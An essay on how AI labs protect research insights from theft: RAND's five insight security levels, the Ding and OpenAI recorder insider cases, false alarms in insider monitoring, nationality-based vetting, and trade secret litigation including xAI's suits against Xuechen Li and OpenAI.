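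The number of people who know a secret matters because small risks add up. If each person has an independent 1% chance of passing it on in a given year, a secret known to 200 people has about an 87% chance of leaking that year, compared with about 5% for a secret known to five. The 1% is only an assumption, but at similar rates, cutting the number of people still greatly reduces the risk.

OpenAI already works this way to some extent. *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* (McKay) summarises a *Financial Times* report on the company's "information tenting", which limits who can see sensitive algorithms and where staff may discuss them. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company applied such rules to its o1 model, keeping each team's code, data and conversations separate.

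People still need to work across these boundaries, so RAND's usual solution is for the team that owns a secret to give other teams a summary that answers their question without revealing the method. At higher levels, preparing and transferring that summary becomes a formal procedure.

### One training recipe at five levels

The five insight levels differ most in how strictly a lab enforces these divisions.

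| Level | How the lab divides insights | Other typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No divisions | Monitoring software on important computers; test models off the public internet |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it | Encrypted devices; security training; exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and monitoring | Staff screening; no personal devices for research; no USB drives |
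| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Isolated networks; travel approval; exit searches; shielded rooms |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers for the top compartments | Cleared staff; no remote work; possibly on-site housing |

To see what each level achieves, suppose a lab has a new recipe for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The recipe achieves the same result with half the computing power. It exists as 40,000 lines of code, as a ten-page document and in the heads of the five researchers who developed it. A separate data team needs to know which practice tasks suit it best. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues work through a similar request at each of their own levels.

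ISL1 adds little beyond basic security. It should stop an amateur who scans the internet for unprotected test systems or emails an infected spreadsheet. Staff sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights. But any employee, including everyone on the data team, can open the code and the document, so an attacker who takes over one account can get both.

Under ISL2, only people who need the recipe can open its files. The data team's manager asks the recipe team for help and receives a summary of which tasks work best. A hacker who takes over a data researcher's account finds the summary but not the recipe, and someone who steals a researcher's laptop finds an encrypted disk. Limiting access this way depends on managers' judgement, and a team lead in a hurry may send the whole document. The five researchers can still copy the code to a USB drive.

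ISL3 formalises the custom. The lab gives the recipe a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Files carry labels that stop computers from saving them to unapproved places, and the lab restricts screenshots and bans USB drives. Monitoring software learns how each person normally works and raises an alert if, for example, someone suddenly downloads the whole codebase. The data team gets its summary through a logged channel, so if a spy on that team kept asking for more, the requests would be recorded. One of the five could still photograph the document with a phone or explain the recipe to a friend.

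At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls all the data team's servers still can't read the recipe. Two people must approve the release of the summary. The operating system tracks protected material into any new file derived from it and blocks unauthorised export. Each copy carries a hidden marker that identifies the recipient. The lab can also circulate slightly different false versions, known as canary traps, to find out who leaked one. Phones stay outside, guards may search people on their way out, and the most sensitive discussions take place in soundproof rooms.

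Staff also give up some personal freedom at this level. They need approval for foreign travel and may connect remotely only from approved fixed locations. Those with access to the most sensitive insights must also report relationships that someone could use to pressure them. People in powerful technical roles must take holidays, so that a stand-in can notice anything irregular.

By now, stealing the code or the document is very difficult, but the five researchers still know the recipe. A hidden marker in a document doesn't help if one of them explains the idea aloud. Canary traps don't work on them either, because they developed the recipe and know the correct settings. A foreign intelligence service would therefore probably try to recruit one of them.

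To reduce this last risk, ISL5 controls where the five live and work. They need clearance under a single country's system, which could exclude foreign researchers. They cannot work remotely or discuss the recipe outside secure areas, their travel is restricted, and they may have to live on or next to the site. The data team doesn't know who they are. Two recipe researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on a storage device under a two-person rule.

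An attacker who breaks into the data team's network now learns nothing about the recipe beyond that summary. A spy among the five can still give away the whole recipe, although compartments protect the lab's other secrets from that person. The lab could split the recipe so that nobody knew all of it, but somebody has to understand how the parts work together, and AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

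A lab may need government help to reach ISL4 or ISL5, as with the top level for weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, buildings and vetting that the top level needs.

### The dispute over physical measures

The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, but they disagreed about soundproofing, shielding against electronic signals, and secure buildings. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states.

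Historical cases support the intelligence experts up to a point. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which the Americans did not find until 1952. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers bugged East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil. States clearly plant bugs when the information is valuable enough. However, these targets were governments, and RAND gives no example of anyone bugging an AI lab. RAND also cites an experiment in which researchers recovered speech from video of a vibrating crisp packet, but this shows only that the method can work.

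Both groups may be right about different labs. A spy will usually choose the easiest method, so a soundproof room adds little while researchers still discuss the same work on their phones or at conferences. The room becomes useful once the lab has blocked the easier methods, which is a good reason to leave most of these measures until ISL4.

The experts also argued about security measures that slow research down. They generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security would significantly disrupt research, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

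### Which insights deserve protection

In its framework, RAND describes the security a lab would probably need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, but deliberately leaves open whether the lab should protect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on what labs should share, which they say depends on how much harm an insight could enable, how soon others are likely to find it, the state of competition and the wider direction of AI development. They also don't estimate the damage a theft would cause. A method that improves medical reasoning raises different concerns from one that makes weapons easier to build, and people disagree about whether society gains or loses when general improvements spread.

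This is reasonable for a security framework, but labs have to label their insights by sensitivity from ISL3 up, which is difficult because RAND offers only broad criteria based on competitive and security risks. If a lab labels too much as secret, more staff need access to secret material, which weakens the compartments.

One practical test is how long an insight needs to stay secret. In the formula for the lead, a leak in month *i* helps a rival only if *i* + *b* is less than *d*, where *b* is the number of months the rival needs to build a model with the insight and *d* is the month in which it would have caught up independently. Suppose the rival needs six months to build the model and would have caught up in month ten. A leak in month two would shorten the lead by two months, but a leak after month four would not shorten it. To protect its lead, the lab therefore needs to keep the insight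 secret for only four months, though it has to estimate *b* and *d* without seeing the rival's work.

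## Employees who take secrets while still on staff

An employee who decides to take secrets has already passed most of a lab's defences and may need only a badge, a company laptop and patience. Two recent cases are documented in unusual detail. In one, a Google engineer copied internal documents for almost a year and has since been convicted. In the other, prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in a meeting room, and the engineer has not stood trial.

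### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. It later described him as a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 Ding copied text from internal files into Apple Notes on his Google laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

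The government said Ding took 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages in all, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The secrets covered hardware and software for training models: Google's own AI chips, its systems for connecting other companies' chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. Prosecutors said the files would have let Ding skip large parts of the design process.

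Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Ding spent nearly five months in China that winter and joined meetings with the start-up's investors. By May 2023, he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. One of its documents referred to Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

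Google first caught one of its engineers in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about his earlier uploads. Evidence at trial, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, showed that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he did this after signing the statement.

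Three days after the resignation, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China, to make it look as if he was at the office.

In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage convictions failed because prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads that ended in spring 2023,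 while their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. The judge wrote that even this later evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme that had backed it (MiraclePlus) and three related investment entities. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google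 Trade Secrets* (2026) lists all five.

Punishments for this kind of theft vary widely. One engineer moved more than 3,600 files, including missile-detection technology, from a California research company. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California.

It's unclear whether the theft harmed Google. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. The acquittal ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Ding took some 14,000 pages, and the theft went unnoticed for 19 months. If a rival had used the files, a lab relying on a nine-month lead could have lost it long before discovering the theft.

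### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

OpenAI found a hidden recorder in its offices ten weeks after RAND published a report in which experts argued about soundproof rooms. The report had no example of anyone bugging an AI lab.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. It was plugged into a USB port on the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September. Meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans and government dealings.

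On 9 October, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. He is accused of bugging a conference room that he had no authority to use. Prosecutors say cameras recorded him entering the room and checking behind the television after the device was in place, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). OpenAI, which has fired him, described the device as sophisticated and said it had evidence that he planned to place others.

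Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state, and as of October they had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

Prosecutors described Alfozan's close contacts with Saudi Arabia when they argued that he might flee. A member of the Saudi royal family allegedly exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with him throughout 2025 and 2026 and tried to recruit him for a new AI venture there. Prosecutors say he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. They also say a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to fly out the day after his arrest. The Saudi consulate offered to help with his bail, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial*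 (2026), which summarises a *WIRED* report. A judge ordered him held on 19 October.

His lawyers said the couple had bought one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia with their newborn son. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, and officials were due to interview him for citizenship in November.

That month, the defence also said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete. On 24 November, the judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bugging Case*, 2026).

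He has not stood trial, and the law presumes him innocent. The alleged messages are consistent with either an intelligence service cultivating a source or a rich employer trying to hire an engineer. The evidence about the recorder is much more direct, but it doesn't show who would have listened to the recordings.

### Which controls would have stopped them

Google's security was reasonable by ordinary standards, with guards, cameras, two-factor logins and a system that logged file transfers. According to the indictment, only staff whose work required the trade secrets could open them. Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. Both could be true, since most of the 1,255 documents were not among the 105 trade secrets.

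The table applies some of RAND's measures for protecting insights to both cases. The judgements about the recorder assume that the allegations are correct.

| Measure | Ding's copying | The recorder at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access lists for each compartment (ISL3) | Would probably have reduced what he could copy | No effect on a microphone in the room |
| Labels that block saving to unapproved places (ISL3) | Might have failed, because he copied text into new notes | No effect, since no file moves |
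| Monitoring of unusual computer use (ISL3) | Might have detected it | Would probably have missed it |
| Ban on USB drives (ISL3) | No effect on an upload | Would have missed it unless it covered televisions |
| Tracking of protected text into new files (ISL4) | Would probably have prevented it | No effect |
| Travel approval and fixed places for remote work (ISL4) | Might have exposed his long stays in China | No effect |
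| Searches on the way out (ISL4) | No effect | Might have caught someone collecting the device |
| Shielded, soundproof rooms (ISL4) | No effect | Would block a transmitter, but not a device that stores sound |

Compartments would have limited the damage in Ding's case. He worked on software for GPUs, the AI chips that Google buys from another company, but much of what he took described the chips Google designs itself. An access list would probably have kept him away from those designs, but not from the GPU material.

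Behavioural monitoring is harder to judge. Ding copied about 25 documents a week, and software that flags sudden jumps could easily have classed that as ordinary reading. The total he sent to a personal account would have looked much more suspicious. The file tracking at ISL4 is the control best suited to catching his method.

Almost none of this would have helped at OpenAI, because a recorder can capture a discussion of unwritten research without anyone logging in or copying a file. The useful defences are a door that only authorised people can open, regular searches of the room, and cameras whose footage somebody reviews. The case therefore supports the intelligence experts in RAND's dispute about physical measures, although these measures cost far less than a shielded building.

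Two other cases help show how much compartments and screening can prevent. Apple limited the number of employees who knew about its project on autonomous systems, and it required them to have "disclosure" status before they could receive information about it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) nevertheless alleges that trade secrets were stolen from the project. If the allegation is true, these limits did not stop someone who had been given access.

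The other case concerns Patrick Yaroch, an FBI agent accused of taking about $1 million in cryptocurrency. He had a Top Secret clearance and had worked for years on a national security squad. According to TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto*, he read the recovery phrases for the digital wallets on an internal system, memorised them and later moved the money to his own wallet. If the accusation is true, a rigorous clearance did not prevent the theft, and a system that monitored file transfers would have had nothing to detect. A two-sentence training trick is just as easy to memorise, and stealing it would leave no missing balance for anyone to notice.

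### How an insider programme works

An insider programme combines several weak defences against people whom the organisation has chosen to trust. It usually has four parts:

1. Screening checks a candidate's identity, history and possible conflicts of interest before the lab hires them. A good programme repeats some checks later.
2. Least access relies on compartments, and removes a person's permissions when their work changes.
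3. Behavioural monitoring combines records from doors, computers and accounts to find activity that does not fit.
4. Investigation establishes whether an alert has an innocent explanation.

Screening when hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who had worked at Google for three years before his first upload. People's circumstances change after they join, for instance when they get a job offer, fall into debt or come under pressure from a government. Such screening works better against a candidate sent to steal secrets. Anthropic says it has already dealt with applicants using false identities and expects more of them.

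Google's monitoring shows how the third part can work. Google stored badge times, login addresses and two-factor records in one database, which automated tools and analysts checked for signs of trouble. One alert, the "Impossible Location Signal", was meant to flag anyone whose badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. The colleague's scans of Ding's badge should have triggered it if Ding logged in from China on the same days. Investigators discovered the scans only about three weeks later, when they watched the footage.

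### The false-alarm problem

Even a very accurate test flags mostly innocent people when spies are rare. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, three of them spies, and its monitoring flags 90% of spies and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 50 innocent people and at most three spies.

- **Spies flagged:** 90% of 3, or 2.7 on average.
- **Innocent people flagged:** 1% of 4,997, or about 50.

The lab therefore flags about 50 innocent people for every three spies, so a flagged employee has only about a 5% chance of being a spy. If the lab repeats the test every month and the errors are independent, it gets around 600 false alarms a year.

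Reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few extra spies. If the test wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent staff instead of 1%, it would flag five of them, and about a third of all flagged employees would be spies. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would barely change the share of flagged employees who are spies.

A lab can get a similar improvement by adding a second check. Suppose an analyst discreetly reviews the logs of everyone flagged, recognises 90% of the spies and clears 90% of the innocent. About five innocent people and 2.4 spies remain, so roughly one in three suspects is a spy. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. For example, someone who works at night and downloads a lot of data for a legitimate project may look suspicious both times.

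The arithmetic may also help explain how Google handled Ding. Its system flagged him in December 2023, but he gave the investigator a plausible explanation and a signed promise. Most people who upload work files to a personal account probably have a harmless reason, and an investigator who hears such reasons every week will tend to believe them. Google's mistake was relying on Ding's word when it had records that could test it. It found the earlier uploads once it searched his full network history. A fixed rule to search the past year or two of transfers after any confirmed violation would have exposed him about three weeks sooner, while he still worked there and perhaps before he downloaded the secrets to his own computer.

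In a lab that relies heavily on AI agents, an agent may open thousands of files overnight at a researcher's request, so heavy activity under one person's account is weaker evidence of theft than it used to be. The programme would need to record which requests came from the person and which actions the agent chose. Otherwise, a patient insider could have an agent collect the secrets.

### Recruiting from intelligence agencies

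AI labs have begun to hire from US intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation published in late November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. Anthropic also says it strictly vets staff and monitors insider risk, and has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

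OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The company also keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta has gone further with its Superintelligence Lab, which occupies a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Former intelligence officers should be good at recognising how a foreign service approaches an employee. It may start with a flattering job offer or a favour, then make a small request that is hard to refuse. These officers can teach researchers to report an approach before it reaches that request, which is a sensible response to RAND's finding that experts worried most about human intelligence. But OpenAI had employed Mahairas for more than a year when somebody put a recorder in its conference room, and Yaroch allegedly stole from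 the FBI. Such experience may do more to speed up discovery than to prevent a first attempt. OpenAI found the recorder after about two days, whereas Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads.

### When vetting becomes suspicion by nationality

A serious objection to these programmes is that they can turn into suspicion of everyone from certain countries. Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, and both cases attracted attention partly for that reason. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country. Law360 also reports that he later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. He upheld the theft convictions as well, so his unease concerned the decision to prosecute more than Ding's guilt.

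One reply is that nationality is a very poor test, even on favourable assumptions. Suppose 1,000 of the lab's 5,000 employees come from one rival country, and all three spies are among them. Treating that group as suspects would catch every spy along with 997 innocent people, or about 332 for each spy, compared with about 19 for each spy under the behavioural test. Foreign services would also quickly learn to recruit people from outside the group. In June 2026, a US court sentenced an Israeli citizen in Arizona who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs (The Jerusalem Post, *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*), and a programme focused on China would have missed him.

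Defenders of nationality checks can answer that the lab would not rely on nationality alone. In the example, belonging to the group raises the chance that someone is a spy fivefold, from 0.06% to 0.3%. Some governments can also threaten relatives at home or withhold a passport, so their citizens may be easier to coerce than other staff. That exposure is a reason to protect those employees as well as to watch them.

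A fairer programme would ask every employee the same questions about outside jobs, debts, foreign contacts and people who could put pressure on them. RAND's ISL4 requirement to report such relationships can work this way if an honest answer does not end someone's career. An employee who expects to be fired for admitting that officials contacted their parents has a strong reason to say nothing, and the lab loses one of the few early warnings available to it.

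At ISL5, the clearance requirement could exclude foreign researchers however they behave, even if the lab asks every employee the same questions. A lab can exclude fewer people by requiring clearance only for a few compartments, but some of those it still excludes may have developed the secret being protected.

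## Employees who leave, and what trade secret law can stop

Most people who leave a lab steal nothing, but they still remember some of its research. RAND's experts thought that even an amateur could learn a lab's insights from a former employee. Trade secret law is a lab's main remedy after someone leaves, and it works fairly well against copied files but badly against what people remember.

### What leaves with a researcher

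Five researchers developed the training recipe in the earlier example. If one of them uploads the code to a personal account before leaving, the lab's logs may show the transfer. Investigators can then search the account, compare the files and delete them.

A researcher who leaves without taking files still remembers the main idea, roughly which settings work, and which promising variations failed. Part of this is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but may never have put into words. At the new lab, the researcher might advise colleagues not to spend a month on a certain experiment. They may not realise that the advice rests on another lab's secret results, and no search of their computers would find it.

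Automated research affects both kinds of loss. More of a lab's know-how now sits in agents' logs, which an employee can copy but the lab can also monitor. A remembered idea becomes more useful to a rival whose agents can turn a short description into working code. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

Researchers change labs often. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses job histories, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its hires for at least two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI loses about 18% of them each year. At that rate, about 36 of 200 people who know a secret would leave within a year, though not all of them would go to rivals.

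Employees can also leave in clusters. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives allegedly left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for OpenAI in quick succession, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

### What counts as stealing a trade secret

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training recipe or the knowledge that an approach fails can qualify, but a published method cannot. The lab doesn't have to register anything, but it must show that it protected the information, so compartments and access lists also help it in court.

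Misappropriation is acquiring a trade secret improperly, such as by theft or bribery, or disclosing or using it in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. A company that gets a secret from someone else is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the secret had been misappropriated. It is lawful to discover the same thing independently or to work it out from a product on sale.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Prosecutors use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which defines two crimes.

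| | Civil claim (DTSA) | Theft of trade secrets (criminal) | Economic espionage (criminal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The owner | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| State of mind | Knew, or had reason to know, of the improper means or breach of duty | Meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew the owner would suffer | Meant, or knew, that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent |
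| Consequences | Court orders and damages | Up to 10 years in prison per count | Up to 15 years in prison per count |

Xiaorong You, who stole coating formulas from chemical companies, was sentenced to 14 years for offences that included economic espionage. Linwei Ding received a much shorter sentence for taking Google's files.

In a civil case, the owner must also prove that the information was secret. In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, overturned Comet Technologies' $40 million verdict against XP Power and ordered a new trial. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, jurors were wrongly told that XP Power had to prove someone could have discovered the claimed secrets lawfully.

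A researcher who recites the recipe to a new employer from memory discloses it just as much as one who hands over the code. But courts let people use their general skill and experience, since otherwise nobody could change jobs within a field. The researcher can therefore use their skill at reinforcement learning in a new job, but not the recipe's exact settings. It is less clear whether a sense of which experiments are worth running counts as general skill, because the researcher may have gained it partly from the lab's secret results. To sue over it, the lab would have to state precisely what the secret is, which may be impossible.

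### Non-competes and inevitable disclosure

A lab could avoid these problems by stopping employees from joining a rival. Employers usually try this with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where most engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI work, voids such agreements for employees. Since 2024, it has also refused to recognise those signed in other states or countries.

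British labs have more options. English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and lasts no longer than is reasonably necessary. Employers can also write long notice periods into contracts and put departing employees on "garden leave", which means paying them to stay at home until the notice runs out. They are still employed during that time and can't start work for a rival. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind had put some of its British staff under non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them.

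Some American courts have reached a similar result without any agreement, under a doctrine called inevitable disclosure. The best-known case concerned a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for sports drinks and left in 1994 to run a competing brand at Quaker Oats. A court barred him from the new job for about five months because he could hardly do it without relying on his knowledge of those plans.

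The inevitable disclosure doctrine fits AI research well in one respect, because someone who has just designed one lab's next training run can't design another lab's without drawing on that work, even with the best intentions. It also lets a court act before the secret is lost. But almost any researcher who moves to a similar job meets that description, so the doctrine would bind them to a non-compete agreement they never signed. California's courts rejected it for this reason in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), as Beck Reed Riden explains. They also require a secret's owner to show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly, and possession alone isn't enough. Similarly, a judge can't restrict someone's employment under the Defend Trade Secrets Act merely because of what that person knows.

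### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to its entire technology stack. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* summarises what the company alleges he did in the summer of 2025:

- **23 and 25 July.** Li received about $7 million for xAI shares, in two sales that the company had arranged. On the day of the second payment, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account, after renaming and compressing them. He also deleted his browser history and system logs.
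- **28 July.** He resigned to join OpenAI.
- **1 August.** He signed a certificate that he had returned or deleted all of xAI's material.
- **11 August.** xAI discovered the upload in a routine security review and wrote to him. He then changed the passwords to his accounts.
- **14 and 15 August.** He admitted the theft in a handwritten document, with his criminal defence lawyer present.

The files allegedly included xAI's "entire code base", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). xAI sued Li on 28 August. According to Li's filings, FBI agents had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before and taken phones, computers and notebooks.

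On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). It required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's material. It also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI had confirmed the deletion. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

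xAI got its order about as fast as the law works, five days after suing and 39 days after the alleged upload. It found the upload in 17 days, far sooner than Google found Ding's. Li also lived within the court's jurisdiction, and examiners had files to look for. Even so, 39 days is plenty of time to copy the files again or show them to someone, and an order to delete them doesn't remove what Li remembers.

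Because of the criminal investigation, Li then invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself in the civil case, and the judge let him do so question by question. xAI's suit against him was still open in June 2026, and he denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Why xAI lost against OpenAI

xAI filed a separate suit against OpenAI in September 2025. It argued that its rival had hired the eight people as part of a scheme to obtain its secrets. Several of them had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and some had downloaded xAI material while negotiating job offers. Besides Li, xAI accused an engineer named Jimmy Fraiture of copying source code. The allegations against others were weaker. Courthouse News reported that one had tried and failed to open an internal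 xAI document after starting at OpenAI, and that xAI did not claim that two others had taken anything.

Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. She found that the complaint described what employees did before they joined OpenAI and very little of what OpenAI did. xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received the code, put it into its systems or made anyone's job depend on bringing it. Li never worked at OpenAI, partly because of xAI's own restraining order, so xAI also couldn't hold OpenAI responsible for him as an employer.

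The company then asked for six months to investigate. The judge refused, saying the company should have done that before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI's new complaint in March concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to xAI, OpenAI knew that its next ChatGPT update could not compete with Grok 4, xAI's new model, on complex reasoning. It was also behind in reinforcement learning and other methods applied after initial training, which Li understood. xAI concluded that OpenAI had asked about his work to get its secrets.

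On 15 June 2026, Judge Lin dismissed this version too, with prejudice, which means that xAI cannot file it again. She rejected each of the steps that would have connected OpenAI to a theft:

- **Inducement.** OpenAI had asked Li to discuss his previous work, which the judge called "a routine part of the hiring process", as quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). Without more, she could not infer that OpenAI had pressed him to reveal anything confidential. A different rule could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", she wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).
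- **Disclosure.** xAI had not shown that Li revealed its secrets in the presentation, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported.
- **Knowledge.** Nor had it shown that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any. At most, the complaint described the passive receipt of information, which is not misappropriation under the DTSA, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

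The judge ruled only on whether xAI's allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. She did not decide whether Li took the code or whether OpenAI learned anything from him. OpenAI says it never acquired any of xAI's secrets.

xAI gave notice on 13 July that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI asked Judge Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal fees. It argued that xAI had sued to discourage its staff from joining a rival, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reported.

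The June ruling matters more than the February one for a lab that fears losing tacit knowledge. A job interview is an obvious occasion for a researcher to explain how the old lab does things. Under the June ruling, the old lab would need evidence of what the candidate said, and of what the interviewers knew or intended, before it could demand the rival's records, and it will rarely have that evidence.

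### Proving that a rival used a secret

If xAI had got further, it would still have had to connect its secrets to something OpenAI built. In other industries, the product often provides the evidence. Autodesk could continue a case against a rival because the rival's software had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's. A language model provides less such evidence, since even its makers can't fully explain how it works, and a better training recipe may only make it cheaper or somewhat more capable.

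In 2019, the self-driving car company WeRide won a preliminary injunction against a new competitor, AllRide, without being able to inspect its code. Such an injunction restrains a defendant until trial. WeRide's former chief executive was linked to AllRide, which demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another former WeRide employee's last day. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof that WeRide's code required.

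Beck Reed Riden suggests that AI companies could use the same reasoning about speed. That may become harder as research accelerates, because an expert who says that a lab could not have built something in ten weeks now has to allow for thousands of agents working day and night. The agents' logs could also help the defence if they record how the lab reached a result on its own. If they contain no such record, they could be the plaintiff's best evidence, but only once a court has ordered the lab to hand them over.

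### Whether lawsuits deter leaks

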